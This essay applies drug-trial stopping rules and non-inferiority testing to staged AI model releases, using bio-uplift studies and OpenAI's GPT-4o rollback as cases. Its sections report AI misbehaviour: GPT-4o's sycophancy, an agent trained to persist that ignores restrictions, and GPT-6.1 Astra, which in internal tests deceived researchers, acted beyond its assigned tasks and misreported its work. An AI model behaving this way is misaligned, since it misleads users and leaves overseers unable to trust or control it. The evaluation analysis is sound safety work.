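Some medical trials have used unequal boundaries. DeMets and colleagues describe MERIT-HF, a trial of the beta-blocker metoprolol in patients with heart failure. Its success boundary was 3.5 standard errors at every interim look and 2.05 at the end, while its harm boundary began at −2.6 and narrowed to −2.3. Doctors had long avoided beta-blockers in these patients for fear of harming them, so the planners required less evidence to stop for harm. Metoprolol turned out to save lives, and the easier harm boundary did not keep the trial from crossing the much stricter success boundary halfway through.

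DeMets and colleagues think that asymmetric boundaries are rarer than they should be, although most committees apply some asymmetry informally. They advise using equal boundaries to compare two proven treatments and unequal ones to compare a new treatment with an established one. A staged release is usually closer to the second case, because the new model, even if well tested, isn't proven in the way the old one is.

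They also advise committees to demand stronger evidence of harm when a treatment is already in general use. This advice transfers less well to a company that hosts its own model. Doctors who believe in a drug will keep prescribing it unless trial results persuade them to stop, but the company can move every user back to the old version without persuading anyone. A fault also reaches more people as a release grows, so the company has little reason to demand stronger evidence at later stages. The advice fits better when a company has published a model for download, since users will keep the model unless the evidence convinces them to stop.

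### When an early harm trend reverses

The best argument against a harm boundary that is easy to cross is that some early harm trends go away. ISIS-1 tested the drug atenolol against a placebo after a heart attack. Early on, deaths in the atenolol group were higher by two standard deviations, but the committee let the trial continue. After about 16,000 patients, atenolol had cut deaths by 15%. DeMets and colleagues say that reversals this large are uncommon.

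MERIT-HF's harm boundary would not have stopped ISIS-1, because the trial's early trend of −2 was above the boundary of −2.6. The gsDesign default might have stopped it. If the first look comes after more than about 15% of the data, the default harm boundary at that look is higher than −2, so a trial with ISIS-1's early trend would cross it. A committee that followed the default could have abandoned a drug that saves lives. A schedule that stops trials for harm more readily is therefore a risk in medicine, where an abandoned treatment may never get another trial.

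HERS, which tested hormone therapy in about 2,700 women with heart disease, showed a different kind of reversal. After one year, the women on hormones had 1.8 times the risk of further coronary disease. By four years the ratio was 0.99, with a confidence interval from 0.8 to 1.2. That doesn't prove the early trend was only noise. The investigators thought the early risk might be real and advised women with heart disease not to start the therapy, though those already taking it might reasonably continue. Stopping the trial after a year would have given doctors the wrong answer about long-term use, but the first year's risk was still important to women deciding whether to start.

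An AI model could show a similar pattern if users make more mistakes while they learn how it behaves. The four-year result would then correspond to the experience of settled users. An operator can plan to report results for new and settled users separately, but it shouldn't dismiss harm in the first weeks just because it expects the harm to fade, since each new group of users has to go through those weeks.

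Very strict early rules can reject a beneficial drug. Yung and colleagues applied several rules retrospectively to POLARIX, a lymphoma trial, and assumed a drug that truly cuts the death rate by 20%. One rule required the 95% confidence interval to exclude a 30% increase in deaths at each of four looks. To pass the first look, the drug would have had to show at least a 14% reduction in deaths. It would have passed all four looks only 58% of the time, compared with 82% under a rule that was more lenient at the early looks. Both rules require evidence of safety at every look, which is much harder to provide than an absence of strong evidence of harm, so an ordinary harm boundary would reject such a drug less often.

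Waiting can also confirm the harm. PROMISE tested milrinone, which improves heart function and exercise capacity in people with heart failure. The trial used symmetrical O'Brien-Fleming-type boundaries, and its results moved steadily towards the harm boundary. The committee waited, partly because patients might accept some added risk for a better daily life, and partly because even a neutral result on survival would have been useful. By the time the trial crossed the boundary, 168 of 561 patients on milrinone had died (29.9%), compared with 127 of 527 on placebo (24.1%). The two-sided p-value was 0.038, which corresponds to a z-score of about −2.1. Even that result would not have crossed MERIT-HF's harm boundary, but a boundary near −1.8, like the gsDesign default with four equally spaced looks, would probably have ended the trial sooner.

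In the larger vesnarinone trial, VEST, the O'Brien-Fleming boundaries were even stricter because the trial compared two doses with placebo and split its error rate between the two comparisons. The committee looked at the data more often as the trend worsened. The 60 mg group crossed the harm boundary only when the trial had reached its planned number of placebo deaths, so the boundary barely shortened the trial. About 50 more patients died in that group than would have at the placebo group's death rate.

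These trials had few options between continuing and stopping, but an operator can hold a release at its current size and collect more data without exposing a larger share of users. Suppose the new model is about 9 percentage points behind after 400 conversations per model, a z-score of −2.5, and the operator holds the release until each model has handled 2,000. If the models are equal, the z-score will then average about −1.1. If the new model is 9 points worse, it will average about −5.6. The wait therefore helps the operator distinguish a false alarm, as in ISIS-1, from real harm, as in PROMISE. If the harm is real, about 140 more requests will go unsolved during the wait.

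So an operator can use a permissive boundary such as −2.40 to stop a release from growing, and require stronger evidence before permanently abandoning the model. Only pausing the rollout is unsuitable for severe or irreversible harms. If a new model may be giving people dangerous medical advice, the operator should move its users back to the previous model at once.

### Evidence that the boundary doesn't use

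A committee may have good reason to stop before the data cross any boundary. CARET tested beta-carotene and retinol, a form of vitamin A, in smokers and asbestos workers, who have a high risk of lung cancer. The treated group developed 28% more lung cancer than the placebo group. The increase did not meet the trial's stopping criteria, but a Finnish trial of beta-carotene in smokers had just found a similar one. The CARET committee recommended ending treatment, and the trial stopped 21 months early. An operator might likewise halt a release at a z-score of −1.5 if another product with the same training change had already shown the same fault.

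Harm can also be confined to one group. PACK tested the drug ketanserin in 3,899 patients with poor circulation in their legs. Among those who also took diuretics that lower potassium, 35 died on ketanserin and 15 on placebo, while the other patients showed no such trend. The committee took only the patients on these diuretics off the trial. Similarly, an AI developer could withdraw a new assistant model from one language or tool and leave it running elsewhere.

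DeMets and colleagues would allow this only in exceptional cases, because someone who searches enough subgroups at enough looks will find one that seems to be harmed. They recommend testing whether the effect in the subgroup differs from the effect in everyone else, and asking whether there is a plausible mechanism. An operator can check a suspected harm more easily than investigators in a drug trial can. It can hold the release for the suspect subgroup, collect a fresh sample of that subgroup's conversations, and test the new sample without the data that raised the suspicion.

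## Detecting harm and ruling it out are different tests

A release can finish without crossing its harm boundary and still be harmful. Suppose both models in the invented release have solved 240 requests after 400 conversations each. The z-score is 0, far from any harm boundary. But the 95% confidence interval for the true difference runs from 6.8 percentage points worse to 6.8 points better, so the new model could still be failing one more request in twenty than the old one.

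A harm boundary tests the null hypothesis that the new model is no worse than the old one. The operator keeps expanding the release until the test rejects that hypothesis, so anyone who wants to stop it has to produce the evidence. A non-inferiority test starts instead from the null hypothesis that the new model is worse by at least some margin. The margin is the largest worsening the operator would accept, say 3 points. The operator holds the release until the test rejects this hypothesis, which puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to expand.

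To run a non-inferiority test, the operator adds the margin to the observed difference, then divides by the standard error. If the models perform equally over 400 conversations each, the result is (0 + 3) / 3.46, or 0.87. This is well below 1.96, so the release stays at its current size. Under a harm test, the operator could have expanded it on the same data.

The table shows how the two tests depend on the amount of data, for a single look with a one-sided false-alarm rate of 2.5%.

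| Conversations per model | Chance that a model 3 points worse gets through a harm test | Chance that an equally good model gets through a non-inferiority test |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 91% | 9% |
| 400 | 86% | 14% |
| 2,000 | 51% | 49% |
| 8,000 | 3% | 97% |

At 200 conversations per model, almost every model passes the harm test and almost none passes the non-inferiority test, whether the model is good or bad. The choice of test also affects how much data teams want to collect. A team that only has to pass a harm test does better with little data, while a team that has to pass a non-inferiority test has a reason to collect more.

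With enough data, an operator can find both that a model is different and that the difference is too small to matter. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) compares safety scores when models run inside different scaffolds, the software that organises a model's prompts and actions. It uses an equivalence test, which applies the margin in both directions, and sets the margin at 2 points. A scaffold called ReAct made a statistically significant difference overall (p = 0.017), but the interval for that difference lay entirely within 2 points of zero. Only 4 of the 12 comparisons on individual benchmarks met the same standard.

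### When harm is rare

Every conversation gives the operator data on the solve rate. Deaths in a drug trial and leaks of private data by an assistant are rare, so even a large study may contain too few of them to detect harm or rule it out. An example from the gsDesign developers is a trial with 1,600 patients, looks after 6, 23 and 40 deaths, and a Pocock-like harm schedule with a total of 10%. At the first look, the data cross the harm boundary only if all six deaths are in the group taking the new drug.

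If the drug raises the death rate by half, the trial has a 38.8% chance of crossing the harm boundary at any of the three looks. The committee sees no harm signal in the other 61% of such trials.

An even split of deaths doesn't rule out harm. With 20 deaths in each group, the one-sided 95% upper limit for the ratio of death rates is about 1.8, so the drug could still be raising the death rate by half. A single look after 40 deaths excludes a ratio of 1.5 only if no more than 18 of them occurred in the new drug's group. A harmless drug would pass this test only 32% of the time, and raising that chance to 90% would take about 210 deaths.

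An operator might read 3,000 conversations with the new model and find no harmful reply. If the true rate of harmful replies is p, the chance of 3,000 clean conversations is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰, which equals 5% when p is about 0.001. The operator can therefore be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 1 in 1,000. For n clean conversations, the 95% upper limit is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, a service with a million conversations a day would produce a thousand harmful replies daily.

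The calculation assumes that the conversations are independent and typical of what users will do, and that the reviewers recognise every harmful reply. If they catch only half, the limit doubles to 1 in 500. The limit is also on the new model's rate alone, not on its increase over the old model's. If the old model gives a harmful reply once in 10,000 conversations and the new one does so twice as often, the new one still has a 55% chance of giving none in 3,000 conversations.

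A clean result can be strong evidence when the harm is common. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that 299 clean trials are enough to exclude a rate of 1%. If a model gives no harmful answers to the 520 harmful prompts in the AdvBench benchmark, the odds that its true rate is 0.5% rather than 1% rise by a factor of about 14. The same result raises the odds of 0.05% rather than 0.1% by a factor of only 1.3. For any rate below about 1 in 70,000, even 100,000 clean prompts can't double the odds that the true rate is half that rate rather than the full rate.

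Kaur therefore recommends tests that better distinguish safe models from unsafe ones, instead of ever larger benchmarks. If a team of attackers would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, a single failed attack multiplies the odds that the model is safe by nine. These rates are invented, and estimating real ones would require models already known to be safe or unsafe, which nobody has for the rarest harms.

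### Choosing a margin before the data

A non-inferiority test can support the claim that a cheaper, compressed model is no worse than the original by more than the margin. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a guide for engineers, recommends declaring the margin before the experiment and calculating a 95% confidence interval for the difference afterward. The compressed model passes if the whole interval lies above minus the margin.

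Smaller margins require many more conversations. If the compressed model is truly as good as the original, a 90% chance of passing takes about 5,600 conversations per model with a margin of 3 points, 12,600 with a margin of 2 and 50,000 with a margin of 1. If it is truly 1 point worse, even a margin of 2 takes about 50,000, because the true difference is then only 1 point from the margin.

This gives the operator an incentive to choose a wide margin, but the margin should depend on what users stand to lose and gain. A 2-point fall in the solve rate might be acceptable if it halved the cost of an assistant, but a 2-point rise in dangerous medical advice would not be. *Safety Under Scaffolding* uses a 2-point margin and justifies this as the smallest difference that could plausibly affect a deployment decision.

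Medicine has no standard threshold for ruling out harm either. Friends of Cancer Research, an advocacy organisation, addressed the question in its comments on the FDA's draft guidance on survival in cancer trials. It suggested comparing the upper limit of a 90% confidence interval for the hazard ratio (HR, the ratio of death rates) with a threshold fixed in advance, "e.g., HR = 1.3–1.8". A trial of a harmless drug needs about 500 deaths for a 90% chance of excluding a ratio of 1.3, and only about 100 to exclude 1.8. Choosing 1.8 makes the trial much cheaper, but the drug could pass while raising the death rate by more than half.

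The operator has to set the margin before seeing the data, because any result passes if the margin is wide enough. If the two models perform equally over 400 conversations each, the confidence interval for the difference extends down to −6.8 points. An operator that chose its margin afterwards could pick 7 points and declare the new model non-inferior, and the test would then have no meaningful false-alarm rate.

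Researchers can avoid this by reporting the smallest margin their data support and letting readers judge it. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), a study of what language models can report about their own computation, does this with more than 11,000 paired trials. This approach works well for a research paper, but an operator needs to settle what margin is small enough before deciding on a release.

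A test for ruling out harm also needs a fixed model to compare against. If each of five successive releases can be up to 2 points worse than the one before, the last may be 10 points worse than the original even though all five passed.

Requiring non-inferiority at the first stage of a release is impractical for an operator. After 400 conversations, a non-inferiority test with a margin of 3 points would hold back 86% of new models that are as good as the current one. Using a harm test for the early expansions and requiring non-inferiority before everyone gets the new model is more practical. This is reasonable for faults that the operator can undo by withdrawing the model. If the harm is irreversible, the evidence has to come from pre-release studies, which are often small.

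### Studies of biological misuse

The distinction between the two tests matters in studies of whether AI models could help people make biological weapons. Researchers typically give one group of participants a model and the internet, give another group only the internet, and compare how well they do on related tasks. They call any improvement with the model uplift, which is the harm in this case. The usual null hypothesis is that there is no uplift. A small study will often fail to reject this hypothesis, and people may then read "not significant" as "safe".

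OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes an influential early study of 50 biology experts and 50 students. OpenAI gave 25 randomly chosen people in each cohort access to GPT-4, and everyone completed five written tasks. Graders who did not know who had used the model scored the answers for accuracy on a ten-point scale. Experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher on average than experts without it, and students with GPT-4 scored 0.25 points higher than students without it.

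OpenAI ran one-sided t-tests for each cohort, task and measure, with a Bonferroni correction, which divides the allowed false-alarm rate by the number of tests. None of the differences was significant. Correcting for all 50 combinations of two cohorts, five tasks and five measures would require a p-value below 0.001. With 25 people per group, a test that strict would have 80% power only if the model raised the average score by about 1.1 standard deviations, a very large effect. Without the correction, an increase of about 0.7 standard deviations would be enough.

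OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift" and said that the study could detect only very large effects. A news summary, *GPT-4 Biothreat Risk is Low*, reported this as a finding that GPT-4 was "no more risky than online search".

OpenAI noted in a footnote that the difference would have been significant if the researchers had assessed only total accuracy, with no correction for multiple comparisons. Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University, argued that this was the right analysis. He said the correction is meant for people who try many unrelated comparisons and report whichever one works, while this study had one obvious question, whether the model makes people more accurate. He added that a study can fail to reject a null hypothesis but can't prove it.

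The study gave some evidence of uplift but very little evidence of safety. Marcus seems to be right about the main question, though some of his other evidence is weaker than he suggests. He notes that more experts reached a high score with GPT-4 on all five tasks, and that five coin flips would all come up tails only 1 time in 32. But the same people worked on all five tasks, so the results aren't independent. He also points to a task on which 4 of 25 experts reached that score with GPT-4 and 1 of 25 without it. Chance alone would favour the GPT-4 group by at least that much about 17% of the time.

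OpenAI acknowledged that in this kind of evaluation a false negative may be far worse than a false positive, and that standard statistical methods mostly guard against false positives. The Bonferroni correction worsens that imbalance by making a real uplift harder to detect.

The research organisation RAND ran a similar study with 15 small teams and also found no significant difference. It announced that large language models do not increase the risk of a biological attack by a non-state actor. Walsh (2024), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, thought this might overstate the result because RAND had tested only planning. Walsh added that the same differences in score could have been significant in either study with many more participants.

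### The laboratory trial

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested practical work instead of written answers. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use the leading models of mid-2025 and the internet, and the other 76 to use only the internet. Everyone worked on harmless laboratory tasks for eight weeks. The researchers registered the design in advance, and the staff who assessed the results did not know which group each participant was in.

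The main outcome was completing three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models succeeded (5.2%), as did 5 of the 76 without them (6.6%). A one-sided Fisher's exact test for uplift, which suits small counts, gave a p-value of 0.759. The ratio of the success rates was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models may have reduced the novices' chance of success by about three quarters or increased it more than twofold.

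The interval is wide because few people in either group succeeded. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. At the rates they saw, they calculate that the trial had only about 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success.

Other measures suggested uplift. The group with models had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks. In an unplanned analysis pooling all five tasks, the researchers estimated that models raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Active Site, which ran the trial, reports both no significant advantage and "a positive trend" in its summary, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*

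Whether this trial is reassuring depends on the margin, meaning the smallest increase in success that would be unacceptable. It was a superiority trial, designed to detect uplift, so it didn't test against a margin. Its main interval excludes a fivefold increase in success but not a doubling. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a fivefold uplift in a future trial with a doubled likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. Adopting a fivefold margin therefore means accepting almost any increase in risk short of a doubling. If 6% of novices succeed with or without models, a trial would need about 700 people per group for a 90% chance of ruling out a doubling of their success rate.

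The margin also needs a scale, either a ratio or a difference. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted success rates of 12% without models and 27% with them. The trial does not exclude the predicted ratio of 2.25, but it does exclude the predicted gain of 15 percentage points, since its interval for the difference runs from roughly 9 points worse to 6 points better. One of the trial's authors, writing for METR (2026), says the result surprised most of these experts and led several people to lower their risk estimates somewhat. That is a reasonable response to the small number of successes, but the trial doesn't rule out a large relative effect.

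### A stricter rule and newer models

In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) set their standard for "material uplift" before collecting data. In the study, led by Amazon, 527 participants wrote plans on paper in four areas of weapons risk. An improvement had to be significant after a Bonferroni correction and at least 10% of the measure's range. It had to meet both conditions in two comparisons, one for people who had the model from the start and one for people who used it to revise an earlier plan. The researchers found no material uplift in biology but did find it for radiological weapons, and Amazon added safeguards before wider deployment.

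Fixing a minimum effect in advance is good practice, but Amazon's rule puts the whole burden of proof on the claim of danger. If a model's true effect on a measure is exactly 10% of the range, the observed effect will fall short of 10% about half the time, however many people take part. A non-inferiority test with the same 10% margin would clear such a model only 2.5% of the time. "No material uplift" under Amazon's rule is therefore a much weaker statement than "we have ruled out an uplift of 10%".

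In contrast to the laboratory trial, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that on desk-based tasks, novices with models outperformed novices with only the internet, and even experts. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review from September, reports that the novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as the internet-only group across eight sets of tasks. The review suggests that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical laboratory work.

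The laboratory result may also be out of date. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports on a November reanalysis of the participants' conversations with the models. The mid-2025 models often gave wrong advice and made several consequential mistakes that 2026 models no longer make. This suggests that a new trial could find more uplift, but the reanalysis can't replace one.

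Developers are meanwhile releasing models on weaker evidence. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published by Reflection in November, describes a small trial that compared novices using Reflection's Beam model with novices using another model, Kimi K3. The trial involved no laboratory work, and Reflection states that the study "is not statistically significant". The company used the trial as one input to its assessment of how much risk the release would add. Its laboratory trials, for more capable models, were still at an early stage.

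As of early December 2026, these studies show a large uplift on desk-based tasks but no significant uplift in completing the core laboratory tasks with mid-2025 models. None of them rules out that current models could double novices' success in the laboratory.

The METR post proposes running large trials about twice a year, since each takes longer than developers usually wait before a release. It also urges companies to build safeguards before a trial shows a need for them. The proposal covers only releases that a company can at least partly reverse, which rules out models published for download.

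## When one look shows a capability gain and a side effect

Suppose the assistant in the invented release can also edit its users' files. At the last look, after 8,000 conversations per model, the new model has solved 200 more requests than the old one. The z-score for this gain is about 3.2, which clears every success boundary. But the new model has edited files without permission in 208 conversations, compared with 160 for the old model. The z-score for this difference is about −2.5, well below a harm boundary like gsDesign's default of about −1.8. The operator should launch under its success rule but stop under its harm rule.

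### An action for every combination

The operator can avoid this by deciding, before the release starts, what to do for each combination of results. In the grid below, a gain is "shown" if the solve rate has crossed the success boundary, "unlikely" if it has crossed the futility boundary, and "unclear" if it has crossed neither. A side effect is "shown" if the guardrail metric has crossed its harm boundary, "ruled out" if a non-inferiority test has excluded a worsening as large as the margin, and "unclear" if neither has happened.

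| | Side effect ruled out | Side effect unclear | Side effect shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain shown | Release to everyone | Go to the next planned stage, but not to everyone | Stop expanding, repair the fault and test again |
| Gain unclear | Go to the next planned stage | Go to the next planned stage | Move users back to the old model |
| Gain unlikely | Keep the old model | Keep the old model and study the side effect on stored requests | Move users back and investigate |

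In the first stages, almost every release is in the middle column, and under the grid it can expand one stage at a time. If the harm would be irreversible, the operator should instead hold the release at its current stage.

The invented release is in the top right cell, where people are most likely to argue. Somebody will propose accepting the 48 extra unauthorised edits in return for the 200 extra solved requests. An operator can agree to this if it decided beforehand how many extra solved requests would justify one extra unauthorised edit. Once the results are in, the team that built the model can always find a ratio at which the model passes.

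A guardrail can also pass the non-inferiority test and cross the harm boundary on the same data. Unauthorised edits rose by 0.6 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 0.1 to 1.1, so both would happen if the margin were 1.5 points. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) describes how Spotify runs both tests on every guardrail, partly to catch margins that are too wide. When the two results conflict, the operator should follow the harm boundary.

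### Designs from drug trials

Cancer researchers faced this problem decades ago, because a drug that shrinks tumours can also poison the patient. In 1993 the statisticians Christopher Jennison and Bruce Turnbull published sequential tests that treat efficacy and safety as a pair. At each look, the two z-scores give a point on a plane, which the planner divides into regions for accepting the drug, rejecting it and continuing the trial. To be accepted, the drug must do well enough on both outcomes.

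The false-alarm rate in this design covers every drug that fails on at least one outcome, however good it is on the other. The hardest case is a very effective drug that is only just too dangerous. It will almost certainly pass the efficacy test, so only the safety test can prevent its approval. The safety test therefore needs a false-alarm rate of 2.5% by itself, but no stricter, and the same argument applies to the efficacy test.

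Richard Cook and Vernon Farewell's 1994 guidelines deal with trials that can stop for either a benefit or a side effect. In these trials, the chances of a false alarm add up. If an operator allows a 2.5% chance of falsely finding a benefit and a 10% chance of falsely finding a side effect, a new model identical to the old one will trigger one or the other up to 12.5% of the time.

John Bryant and Roger Day's 1995 design is for small early trials in which every patient gets the new drug. After the first stage, the trial continues only if enough patients have responded and few enough have had serious side effects. The drug has to meet similar conditions at the end.

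Suppose a trial treats 20 patients in its first stage and continues only if at least 6 respond and at most 5 have serious side effects (the cut-offs are invented). A drug that helps 40% of patients and seriously harms 20% has an 87% chance of meeting the first condition and an 80% chance of meeting the second. If the outcomes are independent, it meets both 70% of the time. If they are related, the figure can be anywhere from 68% to 80%, because the chance of two events both happening is at least the sum of their probabilities minus one and at most the smaller of the two. A drug that helps 40% and seriously harms 40% has only a 13% chance of meeting the second condition, so its chance of continuing can't exceed 13%. The planner can therefore limit the risk of accepting a bad drug without knowing how the outcomes are related.

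Peter Thall, Richard Simon and Elihu Estey proposed a Bayesian rule in the same year. Their method sorts patients by the combination of outcomes, such as "helped and unharmed" or "helped and harmed". The planner starts with a prior for the probability of each combination and updates it as results arrive. The trial stops if the drug is probably more harmful than the standard treatment or very unlikely to bring the hoped-for benefit.

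An AI operator could use such a rule in a small pilot. Suppose the old agent takes unauthorised actions in 10% of tasks, and the operator will stop the pilot if there is more than a 95% probability that the new agent's rate is higher. With a prior that treats all rates as equally likely, 5 unauthorised actions in 30 tasks give a probability of 92%, so the pilot continues, while 6 give 97%, so it stops.

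The 95% in this rule is a degree of belief, so it doesn't limit the rate of false stops. If an operator checks after every task, the results have many chances to cross the threshold by luck. The usual remedy is to simulate the rule with various true rates and adjust the threshold until false stops are rare enough.

Bryant and Day's design and the Bayesian rule could suit a release to about 20 vetted partners, like the first stage of GPT-5.6's release. But both compare the new treatment with a rate from past experience. If the partners set harder or riskier tasks than ordinary users do, the operator will mistake the effect of those tasks for an effect of the model. Once the operator can randomise thousands of conversations between two models, it should compare them directly.

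### How correlation changes the errors

The luck that produces a false success in a test of the solve rate can also hide a side effect. Suppose 2% of conversations end in a crash, and a crashed conversation never solves the request. A sample with unusually few crashes will tend to have slightly more solved requests. The correlation between "solved" and "did not crash" is about 0.17.

Suppose a new model brings no real gain and crashes more often, by an amount that a harm test with a cut-off of −1.96 detects 80% of the time. About 2.5% of such models will cross a success boundary of 1.96 by chance. The harm test detects the extra crashes in only about 67% of these. If the correlation were 0.5, which is possible for two common outcomes, it would detect them in about 35%.

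Some faults have the opposite effect. If an agent makes unauthorised edits in 2% of conversations and those edits always solve the request, the correlation is about −0.12. A sample that happens to contain more solved requests also tends to contain more unauthorised edits, so the harm test's detection rate among false successes rises to about 87%. For rare faults, correlation therefore has a modest effect in either direction.

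Correlation between the true capability gains and true side effects of different updates probably matters more. If a team trains an agent to persist when it meets an obstacle, the versions that persist most could solve the most requests and also ignore the most restrictions. Suppose 10 of 100 candidate versions have a serious side effect, and 5 of those are among the 10 with the largest gains. If an operator releases only those 10, half of the released versions have the side effect, compared with 10% of all candidates, even if its tests make no errors. An operator whose past releases show this pattern should make the harm boundary easier to cross for versions with unusually large gains.

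### What a single score can hide

Many companies try to avoid conflicting results by combining their metrics into one score, called an overall evaluation criterion. Suppose the new model solves 200 more requests out of 8,000 but gives dangerous medical advice 16 times, compared with 8 for the old model. If each dangerous answer cancels out five solved requests, the new model scores 160 points higher. That difference has a z-score of about 2.4, enough to pass the final O'Brien-Fleming boundary, even though the new model would give about a thousand more dangerous answers per day across a million daily conversations.

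A separate harm test on the 24 dangerous answers gives a z-score of about −1.6. This would cross a boundary set at the 10% level (−1.28 for a single look), so the operator would at least read the answers before launching.

Giving dangerous answers more weight doesn't solve the problem. The new model scores higher until a dangerous answer counts as much as 25 solved requests. At a weight of 1,000, the score depends almost entirely on the 24 dangerous answers and is too noisy to measure anything else.

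A combined score is reasonable for outcomes that users trade against each other, such as speed and completeness. Schultzberg and colleagues note that a company needs long research and broad internal agreement to design a good one, and that such scores rarely include everything that must not get worse. An operator can use a score for the gain and keep severe harms outside it, each with its own boundary.

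### Many guardrails

An AI operator may track ten or more guardrail metrics. Whether it needs to correct for multiple comparisons depends on how it uses the results.

If every guardrail must pass a non-inferiority test before release, the tests need no correction for multiple testing to control false approvals. Suppose the new model crashes more often than the margin allows. The operator can approve it only if it passes the crash test by chance, which happens at most 2.5% of the time, and requiring it to pass nine more tests cannot raise that probability.

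The same requirement makes it hard for good models to pass. If ten independent guardrails each have 80% power, a model with no side effects passes all ten only 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰). Schultzberg and colleagues correct for this by dividing the allowed miss rate among the tests. With one success metric, ten guardrails and a target of 80% power overall, each test can have a miss rate of 20% / 11, or 1.8%, so each needs about 98% power. At the 2.5% significance level, this takes about 2.1 times as much data as 80% power does.

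If any single harm test can stop the release, the chance of stopping a harmless model grows with the number of tests. Ten independent tests will stop about 40% of harmless models if each has a 5% false-alarm rate, and about 65% if each has a 10% rate. More data doesn't help, because a test's false-alarm rate stays the same at any sample size. Schultzberg and colleagues point out that a plan can reach its target power only if the total false-alarm rate of these tests is below the allowed miss rate.

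An operator that wants to limit the total chance of a false alarm to 10% across ten alarms can test each at the 1% level. With a single look after 400 conversations per model, testing at 1% instead of 10% lowers the chance of detecting a true 10-point fall from 94% to 70%. The operator could also split the 10% unequally, giving half to the most dangerous fault and dividing the rest among the other nine.

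Spotify's rule combines both approaches. A team should release a change only if at least one success metric improves, all guardrails and experiment-quality checks pass, and no metric shows significant deterioration. Schultzberg and colleagues simulated this rule 100,000 times for each of several correlation patterns, with five success metrics, five guardrails and four other checks. The simulated data represent changes to a consumer app, not to an AI model. In the table, a useless change affects no metric, while a good one improves the success metrics and leaves the guardrails unchanged. "Corrected" means the researchers adjusted both the false-alarm rates and the power.

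| Metrics that move together | Useless changes released, uncorrected | Useless changes released, corrected | Good changes released, uncorrected | Good changes released, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.7% | 4.2% | 25.5% | 85.9% |
| All success metrics and guardrails | 5.1% | 1.3% | 61.8% | 95.2% |
| Guardrails only | 11.3% | 4.5% | 61.6% | 95.2% |
| Success metrics only | 1.6% | 1.1% | 21.3% | 84.2% |

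In the first row, two mistakes nearly cancel out. Without corrections, 23% of useless changes showed at least one false improvement. Most of these then failed a guardrail by chance or set off a false alarm, so only 4.7% of useless changes were released. A company that checked only its false approvals would see nothing wrong, even though it was rejecting three quarters of its good changes. When the guardrails are correlated, they tend to pass together, so they block fewer false improvements and the release rate for useless changes rises to 11.3%.

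Requiring every guardrail to pass before the final stage also gives teams a reason to include fewer guardrails. Schultzberg and colleagues say that experimenters hesitate to include guardrails that need large samples, and warn that people may still use the excluded metrics in the decision without controlling the risk. Worse, teams might not measure those outcomes at all.

### The GPT-4o update

That happened with sycophancy in OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o. OpenAI had been discussing the risk for some time, but none of its pre-release evaluations tracked it. OpenAI had not yet made its ongoing research on related problems, such as emotional reliance, part of the release process. The safety evaluations that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, and OpenAI used its tests for deception and hallucination mainly to track progress.

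In the grid's terms, the A/B test showed a gain from the update, and the side effect was unclear. A missing metric may look like a clean result on a dashboard, but it can't rule out a side effect. Under the grid, OpenAI could have expanded the test to another stage but not to everyone.

Another stage would still have done some harm. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the rollback, puts ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week, so a 5% stage would have reached about 25 million. The operator might also have missed the problem if it had looked only at ratings. OpenAI said in the same statement that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

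The update combined several changes that had looked beneficial in separate tests. One added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Testing each change separately would therefore not have been enough, and an operator should apply its grid to the combined version that users will get.

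The company decided to withdraw the update after two days of watching early usage, user feedback and internal signals. It published no numerical threshold for that decision. It first changed the system prompt to reduce the harm quickly, then restored the old model, which took about 24 hours.

Afterwards OpenAI said it would treat problems such as deception, unreliability and personality as reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence came only from proxy measurements or testers' impressions and A/B tests looked good. Any one of several warnings can therefore stop a release, including warnings whose false-alarm rate is unknown. That seems acceptable as a way to catch problems that nobody has learned to measure. The company could estimate the false-alarm rate by recording testers' doubts about every release, including the ones that turn out well.

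### The GPT-6.1 Astra hold

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). The company held the model back before any stage of public release.

Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, relays a *Wall Street Journal* report that GPT-6.1 Astra was supposed to be a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at working without human help. According to the same report, the model had tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks in internal tests. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6.1 Astra Pulled Over Deceptive AI Behavior*, reports that OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, attributed the decision to concerns about whether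 the model stayed within scope, acted only with authorisation and accurately reported what it had done.

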